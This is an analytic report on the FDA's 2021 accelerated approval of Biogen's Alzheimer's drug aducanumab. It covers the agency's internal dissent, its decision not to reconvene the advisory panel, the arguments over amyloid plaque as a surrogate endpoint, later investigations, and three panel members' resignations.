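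In the spring of 2021, complaints from Public Citizen prompted the FDA's Office of Medical Policy to review the agency's dealings with Biogen. The office finished its review on 30 May, eight days before the approval. The reviewers found the contacts appropriate, though in some respects beyond the norm. They also concluded that the FDA should not have used a joint briefing document while its own offices disagreed, and that the document had leaned towards approval. The FDA therefore knew before it approved the drug that it had given the panel flawed material. The panel voted against the drug even though the material favoured it, so the flaw is no reason to discount the vote.

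### The council hears both sides

On 31 March and 7 April, the two camps presented their cases to the Medical Policy and Program Review Council, a body within the drug center that advises on complex regulatory decisions. According to minutes released by the U.S. House of Representatives, the council was to advise whether to approve aducanumab based on the evidence of effectiveness from the three trials. The panel had considered nearly the same question in November.

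The statisticians made several arguments beyond those in Massie's review, including one about the order of the tests. Trial plans often set a sequence in which to test the results, and once one result misses statistical significance, the later ones no longer count as confirmation. The low dose in EMERGE had missed significance, so the statisticians concluded that the formal testing should have stopped before it reached the secondary scales on which EMERGE looked so good.

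They also argued against the idea that ENGAGE failed because its patients got too little of the drug. Among EMERGE patients who came under the amended protocol, the low dose did better than the high dose. People without the ApoE ε4 gene variant had been eligible for the full dose from the start and generally received more of the drug than carriers, yet they responded less. Neither finding would be expected if more drug meant more benefit, although both come from comparing subgroups, which is less reliable than comparing whole treatment groups.

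The statisticians said the clinical pharmacologists' simulations badly underestimated the risk of a false positive. The pharmacologists had decided what to count as a false positive after seeing the data, and left out some patterns that should have counted. Adding more scales could also make the results look less like chance even if the drug did almost nothing on them.

The statisticians' argument about plaque mattered most for the later approval. In EMERGE, they found little or no correlation between changes in individual patients' plaque and changes in their clinical scores. Comparisons across trials did show a link, but the statisticians considered it limited and heavily dependent on PRIME, the small early trial. They also estimated how much of the high dose's clinical effect in EMERGE could be explained by the change in plaque, and could not rule out that none of it was.

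The pharmacologists answered that comparisons between individual patients can hide a relationship that is strong across groups. They gave the example of drugs that prolong the QT interval, a measure of the heart's electrical cycle. They found that plaque removal was strongly related to slower decline across groups of aducanumab patients, and they showed data from similar antibodies that suggested the same relationship.

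The council's members generally agreed that EMERGE was a positive study, but noted that its effect was small, that many patients had not finished the trial, and that its placebo group had declined somewhat faster than ENGAGE's. Some, but not all, worried that side effects had revealed who was on the drug. The council seems to have thought better of EMERGE than the panel had, but the drug center's leaders later told House staff that its overall response to the case for traditional approval was unfavourable.

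The council heard a good deal about whether removing plaque helps patients, but nobody asked it whether that link could justify accelerated approval. According to the minutes, as quoted by the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, "this option had not been presented or otherwise discussed". Advisory Board (2021), a health care research firm, reported instead that the council said the FDA had the authority to grant accelerated approval to any drug that met the statutory test. The minutes are better evidence because the FDA wrote them as a record of the meetings, while Advisory Board was summarising a news report.

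### Three weeks in April

Some time after 7 April, officials in Stein's Office of New Drugs began seriously discussing accelerated approval, and Cavazzoni asked for a briefing to decide the matter. Neither investigation identifies who first proposed accelerated approval. By the briefing on 26 April, Stein's office and Dunn's Office of Neuroscience were jointly recommending it.

Cavazzoni supported the recommendation, as did Peter Marks, who directed the FDA's center for biological products, and Richard Pazdur, who directed its cancer center and had long experience with accelerated approval. The heads of the clinical pharmacology and medical policy offices also agreed. Sylva Collins, director of the Office of Biostatistics, dissented. She argued that the evidence was insufficient for accelerated approval or any other kind, according to Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split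 over Biogen's Aduhelm approval*. The official whose office covered both the statisticians and the pharmacologists said she understood both sides.

HHS OIG found three positions in the FDA's file on the drug:

- **Traditional approval:** the clinical lead in Dunn's office and the Office of Clinical Pharmacology, who thought that EMERGE and the supporting evidence were sufficient.
- **Accelerated approval:** Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni.
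- **No approval:** the Office of Biostatistics.

The statisticians' objections also applied to accelerated approval, although it looks like a compromise between the other two positions. Their reviewer saw no compelling link between plaque loss and a benefit to patients. He also rejected the new analysis of plaque because Biogen had designed the trials to test a clinical measure. Accelerated approval put the drug on the market, which was most of what its supporters wanted, and gave the statisticians a further trial.

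Stein explained his reasons in a memo. According to Advisory Board, he found the evidence "not sufficiently compelling or persuasive" for standard approval but thought the results strongly suggested that aducanumab might help patients. He rejected Massie's theory about EMERGE's placebo group for much the same reasons as Krudys had. He conceded that the decision "veers" from the usual use of accelerated approval. That route is usually for drugs whose clinical benefit would take years to measure, but Biogen had already tried to measure aducanumab's benefit in two large trials.

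The FDA told Biogen on 28 April that it was considering accelerated approval. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees criticise the agency for changing course abruptly after nine months on the traditional route, and for approving the drug after "just three weeks of review". Three weeks separated the council's second meeting from the conversation with Biogen, but the approval came another 40 days later, and the FDA's reviewers had had the plaque data since Biogen completed its application in July 2020.

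The committees' better criticism is that the FDA didn't consult outside advisers or an internal expert group on the new question. Senior managers discussed it on 26 April, but they were considering a recommendation from the two offices that had favoured the drug. The FDA never put the question to the council, which existed to advise on hard cases and had just spent two meetings on this one.

On 7 June the FDA announced the approval. Dunn sent Biogen the formal letter and wrote the memo summarising the review. Stein and Cavazzoni each added a memo supporting the decision, and HHS OIG found no such additional memos for any other drug in its sample. The label covered Alzheimer's disease in general, although the trials had included only people in its early stages. The FDA narrowed the label a month later. Biogen had until August 2029 to complete the trial that would show whether the drug helped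 patients.

Collins and Massie had lost the argument, but the FDA published their objections. According to The Hospitalist, Cavazzoni wrote in a letter of 23 June that dissent over such a complex application should be expected and even celebrated, and called the approval "a direct reflection of this open and robust scientific and regulatory debate". The debate over whether aducanumab had been shown to work was open, but the debate over using plaque as a surrogate was much shorter and involved far fewer people.

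### The question the FDA answered without the panel

The legal test is whether a drug has an effect on a surrogate "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit." For aducanumab, this means asking whether the drug removes amyloid plaque and whether removing plaque is reasonably likely to slow patients' decline.

The panel's four votes bear on these unevenly.

| What the panel voted on | Does the drug remove plaque? | Is removing plaque reasonably likely to help patients? |
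|---|---|---|
| EMERGE, ignoring ENGAGE, as strong evidence of effectiveness | No bearing | Indirect: EMERGE was the main trial in which patients lost plaque and also declined less |
| PRIME as supportive evidence | No bearing | Indirect: PRIME supplied much of the apparent link between plaque and decline |
| Strong evidence of an effect on the disease's biology | Partial: the question also covered tau and nerve cell damage | No direct bearing |
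| EMERGE as primary evidence, considering everything | No bearing | Indirect: members refused to set ENGAGE aside, and its patients lost plaque without a clear benefit |

The panel's vote did not conflict with the first part of the test, since nobody voted against an effect on the disease's biology. HHS OIG describes that vote as one on amyloid plaque alone, which makes the panel look more doubtful about plaque than it may have been.

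On the second part, a member who considered EMERGE unreliable had less reason to believe that clearing plaque helps, because EMERGE was also the best evidence for that. But the panel had judged whether the evidence was "strong", or good enough to serve as primary evidence of effectiveness, and "reasonably likely" is a lower bar. The members also hadn't considered the other antibodies against amyloid, some of which had failed in trials while others looked promising. The votes therefore suggest that many members would have been sceptical, but we can't infer from them how the panel would have voted.

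The FDA could have asked the committee about aducanumab's surrogate endpoint, as it had done with eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease called Duchenne muscular dystrophy. According to HHS OIG, the eteplirsen panel first voted on whether the company had provided substantial evidence that the drug affected a surrogate reasonably likely to predict benefit. The panel voted no, eight to six, and three of the six in favour were consumer or patient representatives. The FDA approved eteplirsen against that advice in 2016 because it slightly increased the production of a muscle protein.

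### Why the panel never met again

The law did not require the FDA to reconvene the panel. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees still call the agency's failure to consult anyone on accelerated approval "a particularly notable lapse", given what Dunn had told the panel in November. Their account of the switch contains no sign that officials considered a second meeting and rejected it.

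On the day of the approval, Dunn wrote to Fountain that the FDA's discussions after the meeting, including its discussion of the panel's doubts, had led it to reconsider accelerated approval. He assured the members that the agency had listened carefully. He explained why the subject had not come up in November, but not why the FDA hadn't asked the members about it in April or May.

The following month, Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni (2021) went further towards the panel's position in a medical journal article, *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*. They wrote that they had concluded, "as did" the panel, that the clinical data alone could not convincingly demonstrate a benefit. By their account, the FDA accepted the panel's answer and then considered a question that the panel had not addressed. This fits the legal form of the decision, but it fits less well with the reviews that the agency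 released. Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* found in those reviews an extensive effort to "downplay and dispute the panel's conclusions".

When the FDA approved the drug, Cavazzoni defended the decision by pointing out that the panel had not discussed accelerated approval, Alzforum reported. Woodcock, the acting commissioner, made a similar point in reply to critics who cited the vote, according to Citeline's *Woodcock Attributes Aduhelm Approval Controversy To 'Process Problems'*. She also suggested that hearing the FDA's internal disagreements could have influenced the members. But the lack of discussion is a weak defence against the criticism that the FDA should have sought the panel's view on accelerated approval, because the FDA wrote the questions and chose not to ask about it.

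The closest thing to a reason for not holding a second panel meeting is that delay could harm patients. Dunn and colleagues argued that patients who waited for the drug would lose brain function they could not regain, and that many had told the FDA they would accept some uncertainty in exchange for earlier access. This is a serious argument for accelerated approval, but whether it also justifies skipping a second meeting depends on how long the meeting would have taken to arrange. The FDA needed to give only 15 days' notice, and it had 40 days between telling Biogen and approving the drug. But it had spent months preparing for the November meeting, so a proper second one might have meant postponing the decision again. It had already postponed once, for three months, to review more analyses from Biogen.

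The FDA also had new evidence to show the panel. It told House staff that its case for plaque as a surrogate rested on three drugs: aducanumab, lecanemab (another antibody from Biogen and Eisai) and Eli Lilly's donanemab. Some of this evidence became available only after November. Lilly announced its donanemab results in January 2021 and published them in March, and the full lecanemab results followed in April. New data are a legitimate reason for an agency to change its mind after a vote, but they are also a good reason to ask the panel again, since its members could not have considered them.

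Researchers outside the FDA were also surprised. In Alzforum's *Fallout Continues After Aducanumab Approval* (2021), Lon Schneider of the University of Southern California called the acceptance of amyloid scans as a surrogate perhaps "the most stunning outcome". Alzforum explained that the FDA normally establishes that a surrogate is valid and issues guidance to the whole field before relying on it to approve a particular drug. A public meeting would have given experts some warning and a chance to object.

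### What the investigators recommended

The House committees asked the FDA to keep proper records of its contacts with companies, set rules for joint briefing documents, and update its Alzheimer's guidance. The FDA replied that it stood by the integrity of its process and that frequent contact with companies was part of its job, according to Fortune (2022). The committees had criticised the agency for not returning to a panel when it changed the grounds for the approval, but they did not recommend that it do so in future cases.

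The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services examined 24 accelerated approvals. It chose 14 at random and 10 because people it interviewed had concerns about them, so its findings don't show how common problems are among accelerated approvals overall. The office had concerns about three of the drugs: aducanumab, eteplirsen and a hormone treatment meant to prevent premature birth. Only aducanumab raised all of the office's concerns. The FDA had relied on analyses outside Biogen's original plan, had approved the drug despite objections from its own reviewer and its advisory panel, and had kept incomplete records of its meetings with the company.

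HHS OIG made two recommendations, one about record-keeping. The other was that the FDA define when its accelerated approval council must advise on an application. Congress created this council of senior FDA officials in December 2022 to keep the agency's use of accelerated approval consistent, and it is separate from the council that met in the spring of 2021. The inspector general suggested three circumstances, all of which aducanumab would have met: the review team can't agree, a panel raises serious concerns, or the company relies on analyses outside its original plan.

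Under this proposal, a panel's objections would lead to more discussion inside the FDA, but the agency would still not have to ask the panel a new question or respond to its reasons.

The FDA accepted the recommendation on records and rejected the one on the council. It argued that leaders from other centers would waste scarce time on applications outside their field. It also said that a center director who had advised on a drug through the council might be legally unable to decide a later appeal if the FDA tried to withdraw the drug. The agency offered instead to have the leaders of the responsible center advise on certain applications. HHS OIG replied that the burden would be small, since it had found only three such drugs, and that the FDA could call on a few council members at a time.

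The FDA's alternative would have made no difference to aducanumab, because the drug center's leaders considered the application and supported it. The inspector general's version probably would not have changed the result either. The FDA says the council consists of senior leaders from its drug, biologics and cancer centers, and the directors of all three backed accelerated approval on 26 April 2021. HHS OIG closed both recommendations on 18 May 2026, recording the one on meeting records as implemented and the one on the council as unimplemented.

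## Was the FDA justified in setting the vote aside?

The FDA had the legal right to approve aducanumab despite the panel's vote, and the agency was correct that the drug removes amyloid plaque. It had a much weaker case that removing plaque was reasonably likely to help patients, because the drug cleared plaque in both of Biogen's large trials but only one showed slower decline. Well-informed people could disagree about that in June 2021, so the FDA should have asked the panel about it.

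FDA officials published their defence within about five weeks of the approval. Cavazzoni, in *FDA’s Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease*, gave the outline on the day itself. Dunn wrote to the panel's chair the same day, and in July he, Stein and Cavazzoni published a fuller version in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Their argument has six premises:

1. A panel's vote is advice, and the decision belongs to the FDA.
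2. The panel answered a question about clinical benefit.
3. Accelerated approval depends on a different question, about a surrogate endpoint.
4. Aducanumab clearly lowers amyloid.
5. Lowering amyloid is reasonably likely to slow patients' decline.
6. Patients have so few other treatments that it is right to accept some uncertainty until a further trial resolves it.

If all six are true, the FDA could approve the drug without contradicting its panel.

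### Advice about a different question

Critics accept that the vote was only advice, but they object that the FDA asked for that advice in public, received an almost unanimous answer and then seemed to disregard it. *Ignoring the Experts* (2022), a law journal article, says the agency ignored a unanimous recommendation against approval.

The FDA can reasonably reply that the panel's doubts helped lead it away from traditional approval, as Dunn told the chair. So the vote probably affected the legal basis of the approval. But doctors could still prescribe aducanumab as freely as if the panel had voted yes.

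Kesselheim objected to the change of question. On the day of the approval, he wrote on Twitter that accelerated approval is "not supposed to be the backup" for trial data that fall short of the regular standard, according to WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer’s drug approval*. Stein had conceded that this use of accelerated approval was unusual.

Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni argued that the statute provides accelerated approval for just this sort of case, in which patients urgently need treatment and the evidence is "strongly suggestive of a benefit" but in some respects contradictory (Craven, 2021, *FDA defends Aduhelm's accelerated approval, while others call for reform*). They are right about the law, because the legal test does not exclude companies that have already run large clinical trials.

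But the results of those trials still matter. Suppose a cancer drug shrinks tumours in two trials, and patients live longer in only one. Both survival results are evidence about whether shrinking tumours is likely to prolong life, and the disappointing one counts against the idea. In the same way, the panel's reasons for doubting EMERGE bear on whether reducing plaque is likely to help patients.

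In a *JAMA* article of March 2021, Alexander, Emerson and Kesselheim had also given a reason to doubt that the evidence was "strongly suggestive". They wrote that EMERGE's p-value of about 0.01 took no account of the decision to disregard ENGAGE. A success by chance is about twice as likely with two trials as with one, so the corrected value is above 0.02. Alzforum added that the value was typically below 0.01 when the FDA had approved drugs on a single large trial. After the correction, EMERGE was still evidence of a benefit, and accelerated approval doesn't require proof of one, but the evidence was weaker than it appeared from the uncorrected p-value.

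### Does removing plaque predict a benefit?

The FDA's claim that aducanumab removes plaque is hard to dispute. The brain scans came from patients who had volunteered for a sub-study, which could have made them unrepresentative, but these volunteers resembled the other patients in the trials, according to minutes of the FDA's internal council that the U.S. House of Representatives released.

The main dispute is over whether clearing amyloid plaque helps patients. Alexander explained in Healio's *Q&A* (2021) that a surrogate can fail because it isn't on the causal path of the disease, or because a treatment blocks one path while the disease advances along others. Plaque could fail in either way, since it might be a by-product of Alzheimer's or might set off damage that continues after the plaque has gone. Bart De Strooper of the UK Dementia Research Institute called amyloid "a trigger of a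 series of disease processes" in Alzforum's *Aducanumab Approval Sparks Backlash* (2021). If he is right, clearing it after symptoms appear may be too late to help much.

Alexander told Healio that a valid surrogate must reliably predict, in varied settings, how a treatment affects patients. Amyloid did not meet that standard in 2021. John Hardy of University College London told Alzforum that he did not believe it had achieved the status that cholesterol has in heart disease. But accelerated approval requires less. The FDA's *Aducanumab (marketed as Aduhelm) Information* describes a surrogate used for this purpose as "expected, but not established" to predict a benefit, so showing only that amyloid was unproven does not contradict the agency.

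A better objection is that the same expectation had failed many times before. Seven members of the advisory committee, five of whom had voted in November, raised it that summer in *Revisiting FDA Approval of Aducanumab* (Alexander, Knopman and colleagues, 2021), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They wrote that more than two dozen treatments based on the amyloid theory had been through late-stage trials without a meaningful benefit, according to Endpoints News' *Alzheimer's adcomm members question FDA*.

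Two analyses published earlier in 2021 had also cast doubt on whether reducing amyloid improves cognition. Edo Richard's group at Radboud University Medical Center pooled trials of three antibodies, two of which had reduced plaque a little without improving scores on a cognitive test. Maria Glymour's group at the University of California, San Francisco, included a wider range of drugs and found no correlation between the reduction in amyloid and patients' scores on another cognitive test.

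These failures are weaker evidence than they look, as Alzforum explains. Many of the drugs removed little plaque, because the dose was low or because their makers hadn't designed them mainly to remove it. Donanemab and lecanemab removed far more, and they slowed decline by 20 to 30% in mid-sized trials.

This is a good reply, but it narrows the FDA's claim by making the surrogate a very large reduction in plaque rather than any reduction. Woodcock did say in June that future approvals on this basis would depend on the size of the reduction. But if we exclude the older drugs because they removed too little plaque, few trials remain that tested the idea properly, and ENGAGE is one of the largest.

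### Both trials removed plaque, but only one showed a benefit

Alexander told Healio that aducanumab's own record undermined the surrogate, even without considering other companies' failures. The *New England Journal* article argued that a good surrogate should correlate strongly with how patients do. In the extracts in SharpBrains' *Alzheimer’s & Dementia researchers challenge FDA’s approval of Aduhelm* (2021), the article quoted the FDA's statistical review, which found it "not clear that there is any linkage" between plaque reduction and long-term clinical change.

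The FDA answered that too few ENGAGE patients had received enough of the drug, because the trial had enrolled more of its patients before Biogen raised the dose for ApoE ε4 carriers. In each trial, the clinical reviewers compared patients who had received more than eight full doses in a row with similar patients on placebo. By this comparison, the drug slowed decline about equally in the two trials. The low-dose groups also had similar results in both.

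If this is right, ENGAGE doesn't count against the surrogate.

This answer has several problems. Matching reduces the bias that comes from selecting patients after randomisation, but only for the characteristics the trial recorded. The same comparison also gave conflicting results for patients who received an intermediate number of full doses, according to the council's minutes. A real dose-response relationship should show up in the middle of the range as well as at the top.

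ENGAGE's results also do not fit a benefit proportional to the plaque removed. Such a benefit would have given its high-dose patients about five-sixths of EMERGE's 0.39 points, or roughly 0.33, which is above ENGAGE's confidence interval. The comparison between doses within ENGAGE does not support the FDA either. The high dose removed more plaque than the low dose, yet the low-dose patients did slightly better, though that difference could easily be chance.

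The FDA could defend the theory by supposing that patients benefit only once a drug has removed nearly all their plaque. That may be true, but the FDA can't use ENGAGE both to suggest the threshold and to confirm it.

Plaque and decline could still be linked despite these figures, because the EMERGE result may be an overestimate. A true benefit of about 0.2 points in EMERGE and 0.17 in ENGAGE would fit the results of both trials, and would still mean that removing plaque helps a little.

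Craven reports that Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni wrote that they had "solid data" for thinking that lower amyloid was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. That was too confident. They had a plausible biological theory, encouraging results from mid-sized trials of two similar drugs, and conflicting results from two large trials of aducanumab. An expert could still judge a benefit reasonably likely on this evidence, but it would be a close call.

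### How much uncertainty is acceptable?

The FDA's last argument was about need. In a *Washington Post* commentary, summarised in BioCentury's *FDA cites patient, caregiver risk tolerance as factors in Alzheimer’s approval* (2021), the three officials said that patients' and caregivers' tolerance of uncertainty had influenced the decision. One senior leader had made the same argument at the internal council when suggesting accelerated approval, adding that this route had given cancer patients early access to potentially life-saving drugs.

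Alexander and colleagues replied that unmet need should drive investment in research rather than lower standards. As the law recognises, need affects how much evidence one should demand, because waiting for proof does more harm when patients have no alternative, but it doesn't make a drug more likely to work. So the FDA was right to count need in the drug's favour, provided it first had good grounds to expect a benefit.

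The harm from approving a useless drug also grows with the number of people who take it. Another member of the council thought a mistaken approval would be worse than a mistaken refusal, because millions of patients might take aducanumab for no benefit and some would suffer brain swelling. Having many eager patients makes either mistake more harmful, so their number alone isn't a reason to approve the drug.

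Patients who accept the risk also don't bear all of the cost. Biogen priced the drug at about $56,000 a year. Francis Crosson and colleagues estimated that treating half of Medicare's Alzheimer's patients could cost the programme more than $160 billion a year, as Craven reported. The FDA does not weigh price when it approves a drug, so this is not a fault in its reasoning, but it does weaken the claim that the uncertainty was simply for patients to accept.

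Whether the FDA was justified depends largely on how soon the uncertainty would end. The agency gave Biogen nine years to complete the confirmatory trial, whereas cancer drugs on the accelerated route had a median of 3.4 years, according to an article by Kesselheim, Bishal Gyawali and others. Alzheimer's trials are slow, which justifies some of the difference. But approval can make the trial harder to run, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to risk getting a placebo. Pink Sheet's *Aducanumab Accelerated Approval Reflects US FDA Flexibility* raised doubts at the time about whether the trial was feasible and how hard it would be to withdraw the drug if the trial failed.

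Most members of the FDA's internal council recommended another well-controlled trial, designed using the lessons of EMERGE and ENGAGE. Running it before approval would have denied patients the drug for several years, but it would have shown whether the drug worked before large numbers of them took it. Approving first was defensible only if the FDA was fairly confident of a benefit and could count on the trial being done afterward.

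### Three separate complaints

Critics of the approval often combine three complaints: that the FDA got the evidence wrong, that it made a lawful decision but explained it badly, and that it should have consulted the committee again. Any of these can be true without the others. Alexander and colleagues combine them when they say that the agency's reviews neither provide a persuasive scientific basis for the surrogate endpoint nor justify the failure to consult the committee.

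Even if the FDA had consulted the panel about plaque and explained its reasoning perfectly, it could still have been wrong about the science. The FDA did ask the advisory panel for eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug, about the surrogate endpoint, and Kesselheim still considers that approval a mistake.

The evidence on aducanumab left room for approval but did not strongly support it, and refusal would have been at least as reasonable. The European Medicines Agency recommended rejecting the drug, and Biogen withdrew its European application before the agency had finished re-examining that recommendation, according to the Pink Sheet.

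The criticism of the FDA's explanation would stand even if aducanumab worked well. In her statement, Cavazzoni said several times that the FDA expected reducing plaque to slow patients' decline. She also said that every study that measured plaque had found a reduction, and that one of the two large trials had failed, but she didn't explain how the FDA reconciled those facts. A panel member told the Pink Sheet that the "billion-dollar question" was why the agency had given so little information to justify using amyloid.

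The FDA answered much of this complaint later in June, when it released its reviews, which included the data on donanemab and lecanemab and the statisticians' dissent. In *An insider's perspective on FDA approval of aducanumab*, Wang (2023) still saw many misconceptions about the decision, although the FDA had explained it in several publications. By then the complaint was fair mainly because officials had never explained why they had not consulted the panel about amyloid.

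Asking the panel again would have been right even if the FDA's judgement was sound and its explanation clear. Outside advice is meant to catch errors that an agency can't see for itself, so the agency can't know in advance that it doesn't need the advice. The panel might have voted yes at a second meeting, which would have made the approval much easier to defend. Someone could also believe that the FDA should have refused the drug without a second meeting, because the evidence presented in November was already inadequate.

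The strongest complaint is that the FDA didn't ask the committee about accelerated approval, because that complaint doesn't depend on who was right about amyloid. The FDA's own defence supports it, since if accelerated approval posed a different question, the November vote hadn't answered it.

### What later events show

Lecanemab and donanemab modestly slowed decline in large trials reported in 2022 and 2023. Both drugs remove a lot of plaque, so these results strengthen the case that plaque removal can help. Another antibody, gantenerumab, failed in two large trials in 2022 after removing less plaque than its maker had expected. Together, the results fit the view that a drug must clear most of the plaque to have much effect.

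The later, larger trials of lecanemab and donanemab don't show that the FDA had enough evidence to approve aducanumab in June 2021, when it had only the smaller trials of those two drugs. They also don't show that aducanumab itself works, since antibodies bind to different forms of amyloid and differ in how quickly they clear it and in their side effects.

In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial to concentrate on other products. The withdrawal was a business decision and doesn't show that the drug was ineffective. But the trial never produced the result on which the FDA's case for accepting uncertainty depended. The FDA could not have known in 2021 that Biogen would abandon the trial, but it knew the trial might be hard to complete and still allowed nine years for it.

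## Why did three panel members resign, and what came of it?

Three members, a third of the committee's standing voting members, resigned in the week of the approval because they thought the FDA had disregarded its advisers. Joel Perlmutter left on 7 or 8 June 2021, David Knopman on 9 June and Aaron Kesselheim on 10 June. In July the FDA narrowed the drug's label and its acting commissioner asked for an outside inquiry, though mostly because of other pressures.

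### What the three objected to

Perlmutter, a neurologist at Washington University in St. Louis, had been on the committee's roster since 2015, according to Endpoints News' *Adcomm member who warned about risk of approving Biogen's aducanumab has resigned*. He voted against the drug at the November meeting. He warned that approving it on weak data risked "delaying good, effective treatments" (Marchione and Perrone, *FDA panel urges rejection of experimental Alzheimer's drug*, Associated Press, 2020).

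Perlmutter told the health news site STAT that he had quit "due to this ruling by the FDA without further discussion with our advisory committee". *FDA panel member resigns over controversial Alzheimer’s therapy approval* (STAT, 2021) dates his resignation to Monday 7 June, the day of the approval, while *Third member of US FDA advisory panel resigns over Alzheimer's drug approval* (Steenhuysen and O'Donnell, Reuters) dates it to Tuesday. Monday is more likely, since STAT was relying on an email from Perlmutter.

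Knopman, an Alzheimer's specialist at the Mayo Clinic, was harsher. He wrote to the FDA that the approval "made a mockery of the [advisory] committee's consultative process" and appeared to have been "foreordained", according to BioSpace's *Aducanumab Saga Continues as FDA Committee Members Resign Over Approval*. On the Wednesday he told the *Washington Post* that he did not "wish to be part of a sham process", according to an extract in KFF Health News' *Another FDA Adviser Resigns In Wake Of Alzheimer’s Drug Approval Decision*.

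Kesselheim, the Harvard physician and lawyer, had also served since 2015 and voted against the drug. In November he granted that there was "a suggestion of an effect". But he said EMERGE was at best two-thirds of a study because Biogen had stopped it early, according to Fierce Biotech's *Harvard's Kesselheim quits AdComm over FDA's Aduhelm approval*.

In his resignation letter to Janet Woodcock, the acting commissioner, Kesselheim (2021) called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". He was resigning, he wrote, because the agency was "not presently capable of adequately integrating the Committee's scientific recommendations into its approval decisions". He asked the FDA to rethink four things:

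- how it chooses which drugs to send to a panel
- which questions it asks, and how it words them
- how it presents patients' personal accounts to the members
- what its officials do with the advice afterwards

He added that when officials overrule a clear recommendation against a drug, the agency "owes it to the nation to provide a detailed justification". He would consider rejoining a committee if the FDA made such reforms.

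### Knopman had not voted

Knopman resigned even though he had taken no part in the November meeting. The FDA had recused him because he ran the ENGAGE trial at one of its sites, according to Fierce Biotech's *AdComm exodus*. Bloomberg News' *Harvard expert quits FDA panel as Biogen drug furor grows* instead attributes the recusal to his public criticism of the trial results. His role in the trial is the better-supported explanation, because the Associated Press also gave it at the time. Endpoints News' *PS* raised the possibility that Biogen had asked the FDA to remove him, but got only a "no comment". Working on a company's trial is an ordinary reason for recusal, so the FDA would not have needed a request from Biogen.

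Before the meeting, Knopman filed comments with the FDA opposing approval, and he and other doctors published a paper making the same case. He told the Associated Press that the FDA should require a third trial. At the public hearing, Michael Carome of Public Citizen quoted him as calling the evidence of benefit "terribly weak".

His resignation is weaker evidence than the other two resignations of how the FDA treated its advisers on aducanumab. The agency hadn't asked for his vote, so it couldn't have ignored it, and he would probably have objected to the approval however the FDA had reached it. But he was still a standing member and could judge how the agency was using his committee, and his work on Biogen's trial might have inclined him towards the drug rather than against it.

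### Which of the complaints holds up best

Perlmutter objected that the FDA had approved the drug without further discussion with the committee, and nobody disputes that it did. His complaint is the narrowest of the three and the hardest to answer, because someone could agree with it and still think the approval was scientifically sound.

Knopman's claim that the result was settled in advance goes beyond the evidence. The FDA might well have refused the drug in April 2021, after the internal council had reacted badly to the case for traditional approval and before officials settled on the accelerated route. Knopman could fairly say that Billy Dunn's neuroscience office wanted to approve aducanumab both before and after the panel's vote, which would have looked much like a foregone conclusion from outside the agency.

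Kesselheim made the broadest claim, that the FDA couldn't use its advisers' findings at all. He based it on the approvals of aducanumab and eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug he had also voted against. He wrote in his letter that the FDA's leaders had overruled both the committee and the agency's own scientists on eteplirsen, partly out of concern for the company's finances, which the committee had never discussed. Woodcock, who received his resignation, had pushed the eteplirsen approval through when she ran the agency's drug center, according to BioSpace.

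Two cases from one committee can't show that the FDA is generally unable to use advice, especially as the agency follows most panel votes. Kesselheim also calls both recommendations "clear", which overstates the eight-to-six vote on eteplirsen. (Perlmutter was a member by then but missed that meeting, according to Fierce Biotech's *AdComm member quits over FDA approval of Biogen's Aduhelm*.) In both cases, though, by Kesselheim's account, senior officials relied on a consideration that the committee had not discussed, so its members had no chance to assess it.

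Scott Emerson, the biostatistician, told STAT that the FDA had previously overruled committees he sat on, but that aducanumab was the first drug it had approved that nobody on the panel had voted for.

### The advisers who stayed

Emerson said he would serve again if the FDA asked him, because outside experts should have a voice in these decisions. Alzforum reported that Madhav Thambisetty of the National Institute on Aging, who also voted in November, explained in STAT why he was staying.

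Thambisetty stayed on the committee even though he still disagreed with the decision. In the spring he had endorsed the *JAMA* article against approval as "an accurate summary of the discussion" at the meeting, according to Alzforum. After the approval he warned that other drugs that lower amyloid might now reach the market without proof that they help patients. But in his opinion article *Aducanumab has its approval*, he accepted the decision as settled and called on "citizen-scientists" to come together and find out whether the drug works.

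He and Emerson had less to give up by resigning than the others did. The FDA's roster, *Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee (PCNS) Meeting* (2020), lists both as temporary members, so neither had years of a term left, and staying meant only being available when the FDA next called on them.

Thambisetty's warning about other drugs is a good argument for staying. By August, two other manufacturers had said they would seek accelerated approval for Alzheimer's treatments based on their effect on amyloid, according to an extract published by Healio from the committee members' *New England Journal of Medicine* article. If the FDA brought those drugs to the committee, members who had stayed and understood the dispute over aducanumab would be well placed to question them.

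This argument assumes that the FDA will call a meeting and ask the right question, which Kesselheim no longer trusted it to do. Advisers can do little about a question the agency doesn't ask, as the members had found with aducanumab. So whether to resign depended on whether a member expected the FDA to behave differently next time. A member who did would have been right to stay, because they could then object at every meeting instead of getting attention once by resigning.

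Some members who stayed on the committee also criticized the approval publicly. Caleb Alexander, a former chair, was still a member when he, Kesselheim and 15 others signed a paper urging that the drug be taken off the market (Alexander, Avorn and colleagues, in *Making the Case for Accelerated Withdrawal of Aducanumab*). In a *New England Journal* article by Alexander and colleagues, the three members who had resigned and four who had stayed together called the approval a "regulatory failure".

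### The FDA's reply and the empty seats

In response, an FDA spokeswoman told Bloomberg News that the agency had "considered the committee's input", weighed all the evidence and taken account of the "dire situation" of patients with few other treatments. She added that the FDA doesn't comment on matters involving individual members.

That summarized why the FDA approved the drug, but Perlmutter wanted to know why the agency hadn't come back to the committee. It also wasn't the detailed justification Kesselheim had asked for. The reviews the FDA published later in June came closer, but they were mainly about the drug rather than the agency's dealings with the committee.

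The resignations left six of the committee's nine standing voting members. Four of them had voted on aducanumab: Alexander, the biostatistician Richard Kryscio, the consumer representative Dawndra Jones and the chair, Nathan Fountain. The other two, Michelle Mielke and Bruce Ovbiagele, had not been on the November roster. The loss was more serious than the number of seats suggests, because the committee advises on diseases of the nervous system and, as Fierce Biotech noted, Perlmutter and Knopman were two of only three voting members whose sole listed expertise was neurology.

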